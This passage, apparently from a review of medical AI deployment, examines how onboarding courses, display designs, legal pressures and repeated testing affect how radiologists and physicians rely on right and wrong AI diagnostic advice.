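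The trial also had no group that worked without ChatGPT, so it is unclear how much the wrong suggestions lowered physicians' scores compared with working alone. Some of the 14-point difference may come from help that the second group missed. The protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists an enrolment of 50, six more than the results cover.

Training specific to ChatGPT might not have helped either. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, so a physician who knew where ChatGPT usually goes wrong would still not have known which three cases to doubt. Her best protection would have been to make her own diagnosis first and check any suggestion that differed from it.

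Other trials have the same gap. The 60 physicians in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* had all received AI training, as had the 72 in a 2026 trial of a behavioural nudge by a team including Sheikh and Alizai. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot that combined a lecture on AI's limitations with a chatbot exercise, but the participants were second-year medical students.

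### A vendor's training for breast screening

The training closest to what a hospital might buy comes from a British study of breast screening. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested whether a Google program could replace the second of the two people who read each mammogram. The vendor trained 22 accredited readers (18 radiologists and four consultant radiographers), only one of whom had used AI before. They watched a ten-minute video about the tool and went through 100 cases that showed the AI's decision, whether the woman had cancer and, if so, where.

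In arbitration, two readers decide together whether to call a woman back for more tests. One screening centre sent women to arbitration when the first two readers disagreed, while the other sent every woman whom either reader wanted to recall. The researchers took past screening records from 45,602 women and paired the original first reader's decision either with the original second reader's or with the AI's. The 22 readers then arbitrated the 8,732 cases that needed it, without affecting anyone's care.

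| | Two human readers | One human reader and the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity after arbitration | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Specificity after arbitration | 96.5% | 96.8% |
| Initial readings by people | 91,204 | 45,602 |
| Arbitrations | 3,449 | 5,283 |

The sensitivities look low because they include cancers diagnosed up to 39 months later, many of which the original readers had missed. The AI arrangement was no worse than two human readers by the study's standard, which allowed a loss of up to five percentage points. It would save an estimated 40% of reading time if an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading.

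Arbitration removed most of the AI's advantage in finding cancers early. Before arbitration, the first reader or the AI had flagged 32.4% of the cancers that later appeared between screening rounds, compared with 15.4% for two human readers. After arbitration, the shares fell to 8.8% with the AI and 5.9% with two human readers. The pattern was similar for cancers found at the next screening round.

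The arbitrators overruled the AI for 93 women who had cancer and 2,307 who were healthy, so about 96% of these decisions were right. Some of the 93 mistakes were understandable. Experts had recorded the cancer's location in 84 of these cases, and in 36 of them the AI had marked the wrong place. In another 44 it had marked the cancer, although in 20 of these it had also marked other areas. In the remaining four, the woman had more than one cancer and the AI had found one but missed another.

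The readers seem to have formed their own ideas about when to ignore the tool. In a survey of 21 of them, 12 said it flagged too many calcifications, and 12 said it was unreliable when earlier mammograms were available. The AI does not analyse earlier mammograms. About 75% of the 93 women had them, compared with about half of all women whose cases went to arbitration with the AI's reading. The arbitrators may have dismissed some cancers because the breast looked unchanged from earlier mammograms. A future course could check how often that reasoning is right and, if it is reliable, teach it as a rule for when to rely on the tool.

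The study can't show what the video and the 100 cases contributed, because the same trained readers arbitrated in both arrangements and no untrained readers took part. One hundred cases may also be too few to teach much about rare mistakes. The AI marked at least one area in about 7% of healthy women, and doctors detected cancer at screening in about 0.8% of all the women. A random set of 100 would contain about seven false alarms and perhaps one cancer, so only a set with extra cancers could include many of the AI's misses.

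Warren and colleagues suggest that further training, with feedback on the AI's predictions and the actual outcomes, might help readers judge when to trust the tool. By the end of the study, 15 of the 21 surveyed readers said they "somewhat trusted" it, the second-lowest of five options. Readers evidently did not trust the tool blindly after the training, but nobody knows how much they would have trusted it without the training.

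### Learning from use

Clinicians who take no course also change how they use a tool. In a study by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, radiologists rejected fewer of the AI's reported clots over time, though perhaps only because they had begun to defer to it more.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) provides better evidence of learning because it had a comparison group. The tool checked clinicians' work and issued a red alert when it found a serious problem. During the study, the share of visits where the tool's first assessment was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who used it, but stayed between 45% and 50% among those who did not. The users had apparently learned to avoid common mistakes before the tool pointed them out.

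This is a different skill from knowing when the tool is wrong. The red alerts marked whatever the tool classified as a problem, so a clinician who always followed the tool would also have received fewer of them. An onboarding study would need to include mistaken alerts and record whether clinicians ignored them.

### The missing comparison

A randomised trial of onboarding seems feasible. *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Fetal Orofacial Clefts and Advancing Medical Education* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned 24 physicians to AI-based or traditional training in diagnosing facial clefts in unborn babies. The pilot taught doctors to make the diagnosis, not to judge an AI's advice, but researchers could use the same design to compare clinicians with and without onboarding.

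The prostate study gives a rough idea of how large a trial would need to be. When its radiologists were wrong and the AI was right, they accepted the AI's advice 27% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 40%, a trial would need about 200 such disagreements in each group. If they were as frequent as in the prostate study, 15 radiologists per group would produce that many by reading 75 cases each. Because radiologists differ so much in how they respond to advice, the trial might need twice as many radiologists, which is still fewer than Agarwal and colleagues recruited.

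A limited search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no study that used automatically discovered case groups to train clinicians. The search did not cover medical journals, including those in pathology, dermatology and endoscopy, so such a study may exist.

The table sets out the main studies of trained clinicians and what each can show.

| Study | Trainees | Training | Comparison | Outcome | What it can show |
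|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ewals and colleagues | 20 doctors assessing lung nodules on CT | Tutorial with three scans, with or without questions and feedback | The other version of the tutorial | Knowledge score rose from 5.7 to 8.6 out of 11; no significant difference in use of advice | Knowledge rose after onboarding; only a large difference between tutorials in use of advice |
| Chen and colleagues | 8 radiologists looking for prostate cancer on MRI | Feedback on their own and the AI's past performance | The same radiologists before feedback | Accuracy with AI was 65.7% before and 64.7% after on the same cases | No clear gain; can't separate feedback from the new reading order |
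| Warren and colleagues | 22 breast-screening readers | Ten-minute vendor video and 100 cases with AI decisions and outcomes | Two human readers instead of one reader and the AI | No worse in sensitivity or specificity; 93 correct AI recalls overruled | How trained readers arbitrate, not what training adds |
| Qazi and colleagues | 44 physicians diagnosing written cases | 20 hours of general AI training | Original or flawed advice, both with training | Scores 14 points lower with flawed advice | Trained physicians can be misled, not whether training helps |
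| Agarwal and colleagues | 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays | Instructions, 50 example X-rays and a comprehension test | With or without AI predictions, all with training | No significant gain in average accuracy from AI | Trained radiologists can still use advice poorly |
| Cai and colleagues | Pathologists grading prostate cancer | Slide deck with a reliance rule | No measured comparison of reliance | Many of the 17 who gave feedback called the rule the most valuable part | What pathologists found useful |

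## What the AI shows during reading, and when

A hospital can also change how clinicians use AI advice by changing the display. It can hide the AI's result until the radiologist has given her own answer, add boxes or explanations, or show how reliable the AI is likely to be on the case. It can even let software decide which cases she reads. Some of these options have better evidence than onboarding does, because researchers have randomly assigned clinicians to different displays. But much of that evidence comes from simulated advice or errors that researchers planted, and none of the experiments compared a display with an onboarding course.

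### Reading first, then seeing the AI

Reading the images first without the AI protects a radiologist's search and first impression from its influence, but she can still give up a correct answer when the AI's answer differs from hers.

AuntMinnieEurope describes the closest thing to a direct test, a mammography study of anchoring and automation bias. Six breast radiologists in Milan read 200 mammograms, and the researchers secretly moved the AI's BI-RADS category by one step on 30% of them. When the radiologists saw the AI's advice first, they followed it in 65 of 180 readings of the altered cases (36%). When they read unaided first, they dropped a correct answer for the wrong advice in 61 of another 180 (34%).

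The two-point difference could easily be chance, since the margin of error is at least ten points either way. Some of the 65 readings would also have been wrong even without the AI, while all 61 began with a correct answer, so the first reading may have prevented even less harm than the percentages suggest. But an error of one category is mild, and a reader might accept it more easily than advice that dismissed a cancer she had already seen.

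The Milan researchers nevertheless recommend that radiologists first read unaided and record their impressions. Those records would also give the hospital the first answers it needs to measure reliance and choose case groups, and it could build lessons from the cases where the radiologist and the AI disagreed. Reading first therefore supplements training but can't replace it, because the radiologist still has to decide which reading to trust when the two differ.

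The main drawback is time. A full unaided reading prevents most of the time savings an AI might offer, and the second look takes extra time. In the earlier 200-case example, the reader and the AI disagreed on 50 cases. Looking again at only those cases, for a minute each, would add 50 minutes. The reader may also cling to her first answer, which would increase underreliance.

### How jurors judge the reading order

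The order of reading also affects how other people judge a radiologist who makes a mistake. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes an online experiment in which 282 adults considered an invented lawsuit. In the case, a radiologist misses bleeding on the CT scan of a patient with signs of a stroke, although the AI has correctly flagged the scan as abnormal. The patient then gets a drug that makes the bleeding worse and suffers permanent brain damage.

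Some participants learned that the radiologist had read the scan once, knowing the AI's result. The others learned that the radiologist had read it twice, first without the AI and then with it, and had reached the same wrong conclusion both times. After one reading, 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) after two. The margin of error on that 22-point gap is about 11 points either way. (One sentence in AJMC's article states the result backwards, but the counts are clear.)

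The 53% is close to the figure for scenarios without any AI, so the extra reading roughly cancelled the added blame for overruling a correct AI. The patient came to the same harm in both versions. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may see a single reading as passive deference to the AI. That doesn't fit the scenario very well, because the radiologist who read once had overruled the AI. Perhaps jurors thought reading twice was more careful.

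In other mock trials, the same research group tested how jurors judge a radiologist who disagrees with the AI. According to *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient when the radiologist had missed a brain bleed that the AI flagged, and 78.7% did so for a missed lung cancer. Both figures were higher than when the AI had agreed with the radiologist. Jurors who knew the AI's error rate were less likely to rule against the radiologist.

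Physicians may judge their colleagues in a similar way. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians to rate a doctor's choice of chemotherapy dose. German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom they appoint themselves, so the physicians stood in for those experts. The most telling comparison is between two doctors who gave the same unusual dose, one on the AI's advice and the other against it:

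| Who judged | Unusual dose, AI had recommended it | Unusual dose, AI had recommended the standard one |
|---|---|---|
| American adults | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German physicians | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| German adults | 4.80 | 4.73 |

The AI's agreement made the unusual dose seem more reasonable to the Americans and the German physicians, but made no clear difference to the other Germans. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, all three groups rated accepting and rejecting its advice as about equally reasonable, so rejecting AI advice doesn't always count against a doctor. It is hard to say which result applies to X-rays, because there is usually no standard answer until somebody has read the image.

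### Why legal risk favours following the AI

A radiologist who thinks an AI's mark is probably a false alarm still has a legal reason to follow it. If she dismisses the mark and the patient does have the disease, the patient's lawyer can show the court that the software found it. Following a false mark leads to an unnecessary scan, which is much less likely to end in a lawsuit.

The effect on her decisions can be large. For the median radiologist in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, the right threshold for follow-up was a one-in-three chance of disease. If fear of a lawsuit made her treat a miss as ten times as bad as a false alarm (an invented figure), her threshold would fall to one in eleven, and she would follow up marks she considered 90% likely to be wrong. The two radiologists in the aneurysm study who felt compelled to follow up doubtful marks described this kind of pressure. Michael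 Bernstein, who led the mock trials, told Bettelheim that he worries about such defensive medicine, in which doctors order extra scans that raise costs and make patients anxious.

A radiologist has less legal reason to agree with the AI when it reports nothing. Jurors tend to be more lenient if she and the AI both missed the disease, but she risks little in court by reporting something the AI didn't mark. Legal worries are therefore likely to cause more unnecessary follow-up than missed disease.

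Malpractice lawsuits over AI seem to be rare. An executive at the insurer The Doctors Company told Medical Economics (2025) that no documented American malpractice case had yet centred on AI. Doctors can still be afraid of being sued. American law generally holds the physician liable for negligence even when AI is involved, according to AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026).

Training materials that tell radiologists how often the tool raises false alarms might help a hospital in court, because figures of this kind made mock jurors more lenient. In November 2026, the American Medical Association asked for a change in the law to protect physicians who decline to follow an AI's recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. Such a law would make it easier to dismiss false alarms, but it would also remove one reason to take a second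 look at a correct mark.

### Keeping or deleting the AI's result

If radiologists follow doubtful AI advice because it stays on file, deleting it might help. A 2023 experiment tested this with 90 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with lung cancer. Six radiologists decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan, but the analysis excludes one who guessed part of the experiment's purpose. The researchers created the advice themselves, presented it as an AI's, and made it wrong on 12 X-rays. They told the radiologists in some sessions that the AI's results would stay on file and in others that nobody would save them. In the last session, the advice also included a box around each suspicious area.

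| Session | Cancers missed when the AI wrongly said "normal" | False alarms when the AI wrongly said "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Deleting the result lowered false alarms by 5.5 points (p = 0.03), which fits the idea that radiologists feel safer agreeing with a machine when its advice is on record. With five radiologists and eight such X-rays, though, 5.5 points is about two readings out of 40. The smaller number of missed cancers could be chance. Most of the harm from the wrong advice remained even when the radiologists believed nobody would keep a record of it. They faced no real lawsuit, so the experiment may understate the effect of keeping records in a hospital.

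Deleting rejected findings takes no reading time, but the hospital could no longer check which of them were correct, and it would lose the evidence it needs to update its training. A log for quality review, separate from the patient's file, would preserve that evidence. A court might still be able to demand the log, depending on local law.

### Boxes, heat maps and written reasons

A box shows the radiologist where to look, which should make the advice quicker to check, but it may also make her feel that no check is needed. In the 2023 experiment, radiologists missed fewer cancers with boxes than without them (20.7% compared with 33.0%). This is strange because the supposed AI had called those X-rays normal and drawn no box on them. The researchers suggest that boxes on other images left the radiologists with more attention to spare. Practice is an equally plausible explanation, since the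 session with boxes was always the fourth time the radiologists had read the same X-rays.

RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) describes a larger experiment that randomly assigned 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, to one of two kinds of explanation. Each physician read eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice, which was correct for six of them. Local explanations put a box around the area that supposedly led to the diagnosis, and global explanations showed a typical X-ray of the same disease for comparison.

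| | Local (box) | Global (comparison image) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Average over the eight cases | 75.5% | 70.5% |

With wrong advice, the difference between the explanations was small enough to be due to chance. Even if it was real, boxes would still give better results overall for any AI that is right more than a quarter of the time. The second row doesn't show how much harm the wrong advice did, because the physicians didn't record any diagnoses without the AI's help for comparison.

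Physicians also spent less time considering advice that came with a box, and were quicker to agree with it whether it was right or wrong. The boxes may therefore have raised accuracy partly by making physicians trust the AI more, which helps only while the AI is usually right. Paul Yi, one of the study's senior authors, said radiologists need to be aware of this pitfall.

The Milan study seems to contradict that warning. Radiologists followed wrong advice about half as often when heat maps showed which areas had influenced the AI. The rate fell from 36.1% to 17.8% of readings when the advice came first, and from 33.9% to 17.2% when the radiologists had first read the image unaided. Filippo Pesapane, who led the study, told AuntMinnieEurope that a confident algorithm can "make an error more persuasive", but the heat maps in his experiment had the opposite effect.

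This may be largely because the errors were planted. The researchers changed the AI's recommendation, but the heat map presumably still showed what the model had responded to. A strong signal beside a reassuring category, or the reverse, gave readers a clue that something was wrong. When an AI makes its own mistake, its heat map is likely to match the mistake. The chest X-ray experiment was closer to that situation, because radiologists had prepared the boxes to match the advice. The Milan readers also always had the heat maps in their last session, so familiarity with the images may have helped.

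*LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* summarises a 2026 experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues on language models that support radiologists. The radiologists made the best diagnoses when the model showed step-by-step reasoning. They were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when it listed possible diagnoses, even though doctors use such lists all the time. Step-by-step reasoning probably gives radiologists individual claims to check against the image, which a list doesn't.

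Boxes and explanations supplement training but can't replace it, because a box doesn't tell the reader which harmless features the tool often marks.

### Showing when the AI is unsure

An AI that reports its own uncertainty could help radiologists decide when to rely on themselves, much as a reliance rule would. At the RSNA conference in December 2026, Manisha Bahl of Massachusetts General Hospital and her colleagues presented such a system for screening mammograms. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, explains that it sorts examinations into three groups: those where a positive AI result is reliable, those where a negative one is reliable, and uncertain ones where radiologists should use their own judgement.

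| | Unaided reading | Standard AI | AI with the three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 61.7% | 73.3% | 95% |
| Share of negative results that were right | 66.4% | 71.1% | 94.6% |

(The summary at the top of Hall's article gives the highest sensitivity as 93%.) Specificity did not differ significantly. Radiologists seem to have used the system, since the study compares it with unassisted interpretation and Bahl calls for "larger reader studies". But Hall doesn't give the number of readers or cases, so the 95% could be the algorithm's own score rather than that of radiologists using it. The three sensitivities are exactly what 37, 44 and 57 cancers detected out of 60 would give, so the results may rest on very few readings.

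The second row of the table has little bearing on real screening. Unaided readers could be wrong in a third of their negative results only if a large share of the women had cancer, probably around half. Where 0.6% of women have cancer, a reader with 61.7% sensitivity and 80% specificity would be right in 99.7% of her negative results. Raising her sensitivity to 95% would increase that to 99.96%.

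Hall also doesn't say how many examinations were "uncertain", and the system's value depends heavily on that number. If most were, radiologists would be reading mainly on their own. A system like this adds almost no reading time and could replace some lessons about where the AI fails, if it marks those cases as uncertain. It would work worst for mistakes the AI makes with high confidence, so a course would still have to cover them.

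### Warnings beside each recommendation

A second AI can also check the first. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians, all with training in AI. The physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. Half of them also saw a two-part nudge, a prompt that steers people without taking away their choice.

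The first part was a line stating how accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical tests. The second was a rating and a coloured signal for the case at hand. According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three language models from different companies rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average set the colour:

- *Red* meant that the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy.
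- *Orange* meant that it was above that level but below 100%.
- *Green* required 100% confidence, and still came with a safety warning.

Physicians who received the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = 0.016). The score covered their reasoning and proposed next steps as well as the diagnosis. In the same team's 2025 trial, flawed recommendations had lowered scores by 14 points, so the nudge may have recovered about half of such a loss. This comparison is rough because the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT.

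This is the strongest evidence for any of the displays, but the 7.6-point gain combines results for flawed and sound recommendations. If all the benefit came from the flawed ones, the gain on those would be about 15 points. Physicians might also have rejected some sound advice because of an orange or red signal, which would hide part of the benefit. The trial can't show which part of the nudge worked, because the same physicians saw both parts.

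Planted errors may also make this method look better than it is, because language models can probably spot an error that a person inserted into another model's answer more easily than one they would have made themselves. If all three models made the same mistake, the signal would reassure the physician when a warning was needed. Mozannar and colleagues tested similar live recommendations with lay people and found no clear benefit.

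The nudge needs little reading time, though the extra AI ratings cost money. Because both groups had at least ten hours of AI training, the trial shows that a warning can add to general training. It doesn't show whether a warning could replace onboarding or how physicians without AI training would respond.

### Sending each case to the reader or the AI

The most drastic option is to stop combining the two opinions and have software send each case either to a clinician or to the AI. Clinicians then don't have to decide whether to believe the AI. CoDoC, which Google researchers published in 2023, is the best-known system of this kind. It uses the AI's score, the clinician's decision and the reference standard for each past case to learn the range of scores in which clinicians are more reliable than the AI. New cases in that range go to a clinician, and the AI decides the rest.

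The 200-case example shows what such a system could gain. Suppose the AI's scores divide the cases as follows (the division is invented, but the totals match those given earlier):

| | Cases | Reader right | AI right | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's score is very high or very low | 120 | 98 | 116 | AI |
| AI's score is in the middle | 80 | 62 | 54 | Reader |
| All cases | 200 | 160 | 170 | 116 + 62 = 178 right |

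When the reader saw the AI's advice on all 200 cases, the two together got 171 right. Dividing the cases between them gets 178 right, and she reads only 80. The gain depends on how well the AI's confidence score separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong, because the system uses that score to choose which cases she reads.

In a simulation on archived British mammograms, CoDoC raised 25% fewer false alarms than two readers with an arbitrator, missed no more cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by about two-thirds. The clinicians' decisions came from routine records, so no clinician knew that software had selected the case. Readers who received only the doubtful mammograms would see a different proportion of cancers, which can change how readily they call something suspicious.

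The argument for removing the reader's choice is that many readers choose badly. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the evidence better, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and rarely to a radiologist with AI advice. Dividing the work is also the only option here that saves a lot of time, since a first unaided reading takes extra time and the various signals leave reading time about the same.

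However, nobody checks the cases the AI decides. In the example, the reader would have been right and the AI wrong on two of the 120 cases, and no one would have noticed. After a bad software update, such errors could become more common without anyone noticing, unless the hospital regularly had people read a sample of these cases. The AI's score also might not show that the AI lacked important information, such as the patient's symptoms.

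It is also unclear who would be responsible for the AI's mistakes. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm from an AI, while another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. Radiologists would have good reason to object to being liable for images they never saw. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) reports that the American Medical Association insists physicians remain central to care and can't be replaced. The association has an obvious interest in that position, but the lack of supervision would still be a problem.

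Hospitals can divide the work without leaving any case to the AI alone. In the Swedish MASAI trial, the AI's score determined whether one radiologist or two would read a mammogram, so a person still read every one. Bahl's system gives the AI an even smaller role, only advising radiologists when to rely on themselves. Clinicians would still need a lot of onboarding under either approach. Even with CoDoC, the clinicians who receive the doubtful cases would need to know how the software chose those cases, or they might assume that a case it sends them probably shows disease.

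## Testing clinicians and repeating the training

Whichever display a hospital chooses, it has to test how its clinicians respond to right and wrong advice from the AI, both when they finish onboarding and a year later. A quiz isn't enough, because clinicians who know more about a tool, as the doctors in Ewals and colleagues' study did after their tutorial, don't necessarily use its advice better.

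### Designing the test

Both measures of appropriate reliance need an unaided first answer, so the clinician has to record an answer to each case before seeing the AI's advice. The cases should come from the hospital's own archive, since its scanners and patients may differ from those in the vendor's examples. None of the test cases should have appeared in the lessons, because the clinician may remember them.

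The AI advice in the test should mix correct answers with two kinds of planted error, missed disease and false alarms. A reader can be good at resisting one kind and poor at resisting the other, as Taib and colleagues' mammogram readers were. The best planted errors are mistakes the tool made on local patients, because invented ones may be too easy to spot. Some errors should come from the case groups taught in the lessons. The test should also include cases that resemble those groups but fall outside them, to catch clinicians who apply a rule too widely.

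Here is an invented test of 100 chest X-rays for a radiologist whose first answers are right 80% of the time.

| Patient | AI advice | Cases | First answer right | First answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | Correct | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| Healthy | Correct | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| Pneumonia | Planted error: "no pneumonia" | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Healthy | Planted error: "pneumonia" | 20 | 16 | 4 |

Relative self-reliance depends on the 32 cases where she starts out right and the AI is wrong, 16 of each kind. Relative AI reliance depends on only the 12 cases where she starts out wrong and the AI is right. In the other 56, she and the AI agree from the start. These cases don't count towards either measure, but without them the AI would always contradict her, and she would notice. At three minutes each, the 100 cases take five hours.

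A hospital can get more out of those hours by choosing X-rays that its radiologists often misread. If a radiologist got 40% of the 60 cases with correct advice wrong before seeing the advice, 24 of them would test whether she accepts good advice. Software could also choose the advice after she gives her first answer, so that it disagreed with her as often as the test required. But the software would then have to make up most of the errors, and they would no longer resemble the tool's own.

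### What one clinician's score can show

Suppose a radiologist resists 9 of 12 planted errors, or 75%. The 95% confidence interval for her true rate runs from about 47% to 91%, so she may give in to anywhere from about a tenth to half of all wrong advice. If she resists 38 of 50, or 76%, the interval narrows to about 63% to 86%. The test counts only errors on cases she first answered correctly, so if she is right 80% of the time without the AI, the hospital would need to plant about 15 errors to get 12 usable ones, and about 63 to get 50.

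This makes pass marks unreliable. The table gives the chance of passing for radiologists with different true rates of resisting wrong advice.

| True rate | Chance of resisting at least 9 of 12 | Chance of resisting at least 38 of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 23% | 1% |
| 75% | 65% | 51% |
| 85% | 91% | 97% |

With 12 errors, nearly a quarter of radiologists whose true rate is 60% would pass, and nearly a tenth of those whose true rate is 85% would fail. A hospital could require stronger evidence, such as a 95% confidence interval entirely above 70%. With 12 errors, a radiologist would then need a perfect score, because the interval for 11 of 12 starts at 65%. With 50 errors, a score of 42 would be enough.

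If the pass mark covered only resisting wrong advice, a radiologist who never changed her answer would score 100%, however much good advice she refused. It therefore has to cover accepting good advice as well, which will usually be measured on fewer cases. A short test is a reasonable way to decide who should get extra practice, but it is too imprecise to decide who may use the tool.

### Pooling results across a department

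A department's results are much more informative about the course than about any one person. If 20 radiologists each face 12 usable errors and together resist 180 of the 240, the interval for the resistance rate is about 69% to 80%. That calculation assumes the 240 answers are independent, but they aren't, because some radiologists resist advice much more than others. If each radiologist's answers are modestly correlated (0.1), the interval widens to about 66% to 82%. If everyone sees the same 12 errors, the result may also depend on how obvious those errors are, so it is better to vary the cases between radiologists.

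The average can also conceal very different people. Ten radiologists who resist 95% of wrong advice and ten who resist 55% also average 75%.

To learn whether the course made the difference, the hospital could train half the department first, test everyone, and then train the rest. This would provide the comparison with untrained colleagues that published studies of clinicians lack. One department would be too small to detect a modest benefit, however. With ten radiologists in each half and 12 usable errors per radiologist, a 10-point difference, such as 65% versus 75%, would have a margin of error of about 12 points, before allowing for differences between radiologists. Several hospitals using the same tool and test could combine their results.

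### More errors than real work contains

In the 100-case test, the AI is wrong 40% of the time. A radiologist who notices this may become more suspicious of the AI than she would be at work, so the test can overstate how well she resists wrong advice and understate how readily she accepts good advice. The high proportion of pneumonias can also shift her judgement, as earlier studies of prevalence found.

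The hospital should therefore apply the measured rates to the disagreements it expects in practice. Suppose a radiologist resists 75% of wrong advice and accepts 60% of right advice. If 1,000 ordinary X-rays include 20 where she is right and the AI wrong, and 50 where she is wrong and the AI right, she will change 5 correct answers to wrong ones and leave 20 wrong answers uncorrected. Her main problem at work is therefore refusing good advice. This estimate assumes that she behaves the same way at work as in the test, which is doubtful.

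Another option is to spread the test out. Two archived cases a day, mixed into a radiologist's ordinary list, would add up to 100 in ten weeks, and she would see the planted errors among many real cases. The hospital would have to tell staff about the scheme in advance and make sure no report on an archived case reached a patient's file.

### How long the training lasts

None of the training studies described earlier retested clinicians' reliance on AI months later, so nobody knows when the effect of onboarding wears off. A hospital could find out by testing its staff right after the course and again after three months and a year. It would need new cases each time, and one set might be harder than another. If half the staff take set A first and set B later, and the other half do the reverse, a difference in difficulty won't look like forgetting.

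### What should trigger retraining

Clinicians who remember every rule can still need retraining because the tool or the patients have changed. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a statement by five radiology societies, advises hospitals to check a tool on local data before they introduce it, and again whenever the software or the equipment used with it changes. It cites a breast-screening AI whose update substantially changed the share of women it would recall, so its users had to reset the threshold.

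| Change | What may no longer hold | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| New software version | Which case groups the AI gets wrong | Old and new versions on the same archived cases, group by group |
| Changed threshold | How often a positive or negative result is right | Both figures, recalculated from recent cases |
| New scanner or scanning protocol | The AI's accuracy on those images | Recent cases from that machine |
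| New patient group | The AI's accuracy and the readers' | Both, on cases from that group |
| Drift in how often clinicians overrule the AI | Any of the above, or clinicians' habits | An independent review of overruled and accepted results |
| New staff | They have never had the training | The full course and test |

Brady and colleagues recommend re-evaluating each tool at least once a year, even if nothing obvious has changed. They also describe running the AI regularly on a fixed set of test cases. This works well for comparing software versions, but unchanged software will normally give the same answers to the same images, so the hospital needs new cases to detect changes in its patients or scanners.

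If the check shows that the rules still hold, a short notice to staff may be enough. If a rule has reversed, clinicians need practice on the cases where the old rule now fails, because they have learned the wrong response to those cases.

### Why a better AI can make trained readers worse

An update that improves an AI tool can leave clinicians trained on the old version doing worse than untrained colleagues. In the earlier example of 200 portable X-rays, the AI was right on 140 and radiologists on 170, so the course taught them to ignore it. Suppose a new version is right on 184. A trained radiologist who still ignores the AI gets 170 right, while an untrained colleague who follows it half the time, regardless of who is right, gets 177.

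A new threshold can have a similar effect without any change to the model. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, and the AI reports it in 40 of them and in 60 patients without it. Its alarms are right 40% of the time. With a lower threshold, it might catch 48 of the 50 but also raise 190 false alarms, so that about 20% of its alarms are right. It would miss two pneumonias instead of ten, making its negative results safer. Clinicians should then be more sceptical of alarms and worry less about negative results, but they couldn't learn this from the screen.

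### What override rates leave out

The share of AI results that clinicians overrule is easy to record, and a sudden change is worth investigating. But the rate can't show whether clinicians were right, and it can stay the same while their decisions get much worse. These invented figures cover 1,000 alarms before and 1,000 after an update that halves the AI's false alarms.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
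| Correct alarms | 800 | 900 |
| False alarms | 200 | 100 |
| Correct alarms overruled | 10 | 80 |
| False alarms overruled | 140 | 70 |
| Override rate | 15% | 15% |

Radiologists in this example still dismiss a kind of mark that used to be usually wrong but is now usually right. They reject eight times as many correct findings as before, but a chart of their override rates would show no change.

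Brady and colleagues suggest that hospitals use the radiologist's final report as a stand-in for the truth when continuously monitoring an AI, though they warn that such labels may be weaker than those from the original validation. Using these reports to measure reliance is circular, because the AI may have influenced them. The AI will seem to have improved if radiologists begin to follow its mistakes, since their reports will agree with it more often, and it will seem to have got worse if they wrongly reject its findings.

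Somebody therefore has to check a sample of cases against biopsies, later scans or a second reading by a radiologist who hasn't seen the AI's result. The sample should include cases where the clinician agreed with the AI, because clinicians who rely on it too much will agree with it even when it's wrong. Even then the figures are rough. If 10 of 50 reviewed overrides were mistakes, the true share could be between 11% and 33%. Sánchez proposes override rates and tests of how well clinicians perform without AI as safety indicators, but says researchers still need to validate them.

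### Evidence that unaided skill may decline

Clinicians who use an AI every day may also get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen. They were taking part in a trial, so the AI was on some days and off on others.

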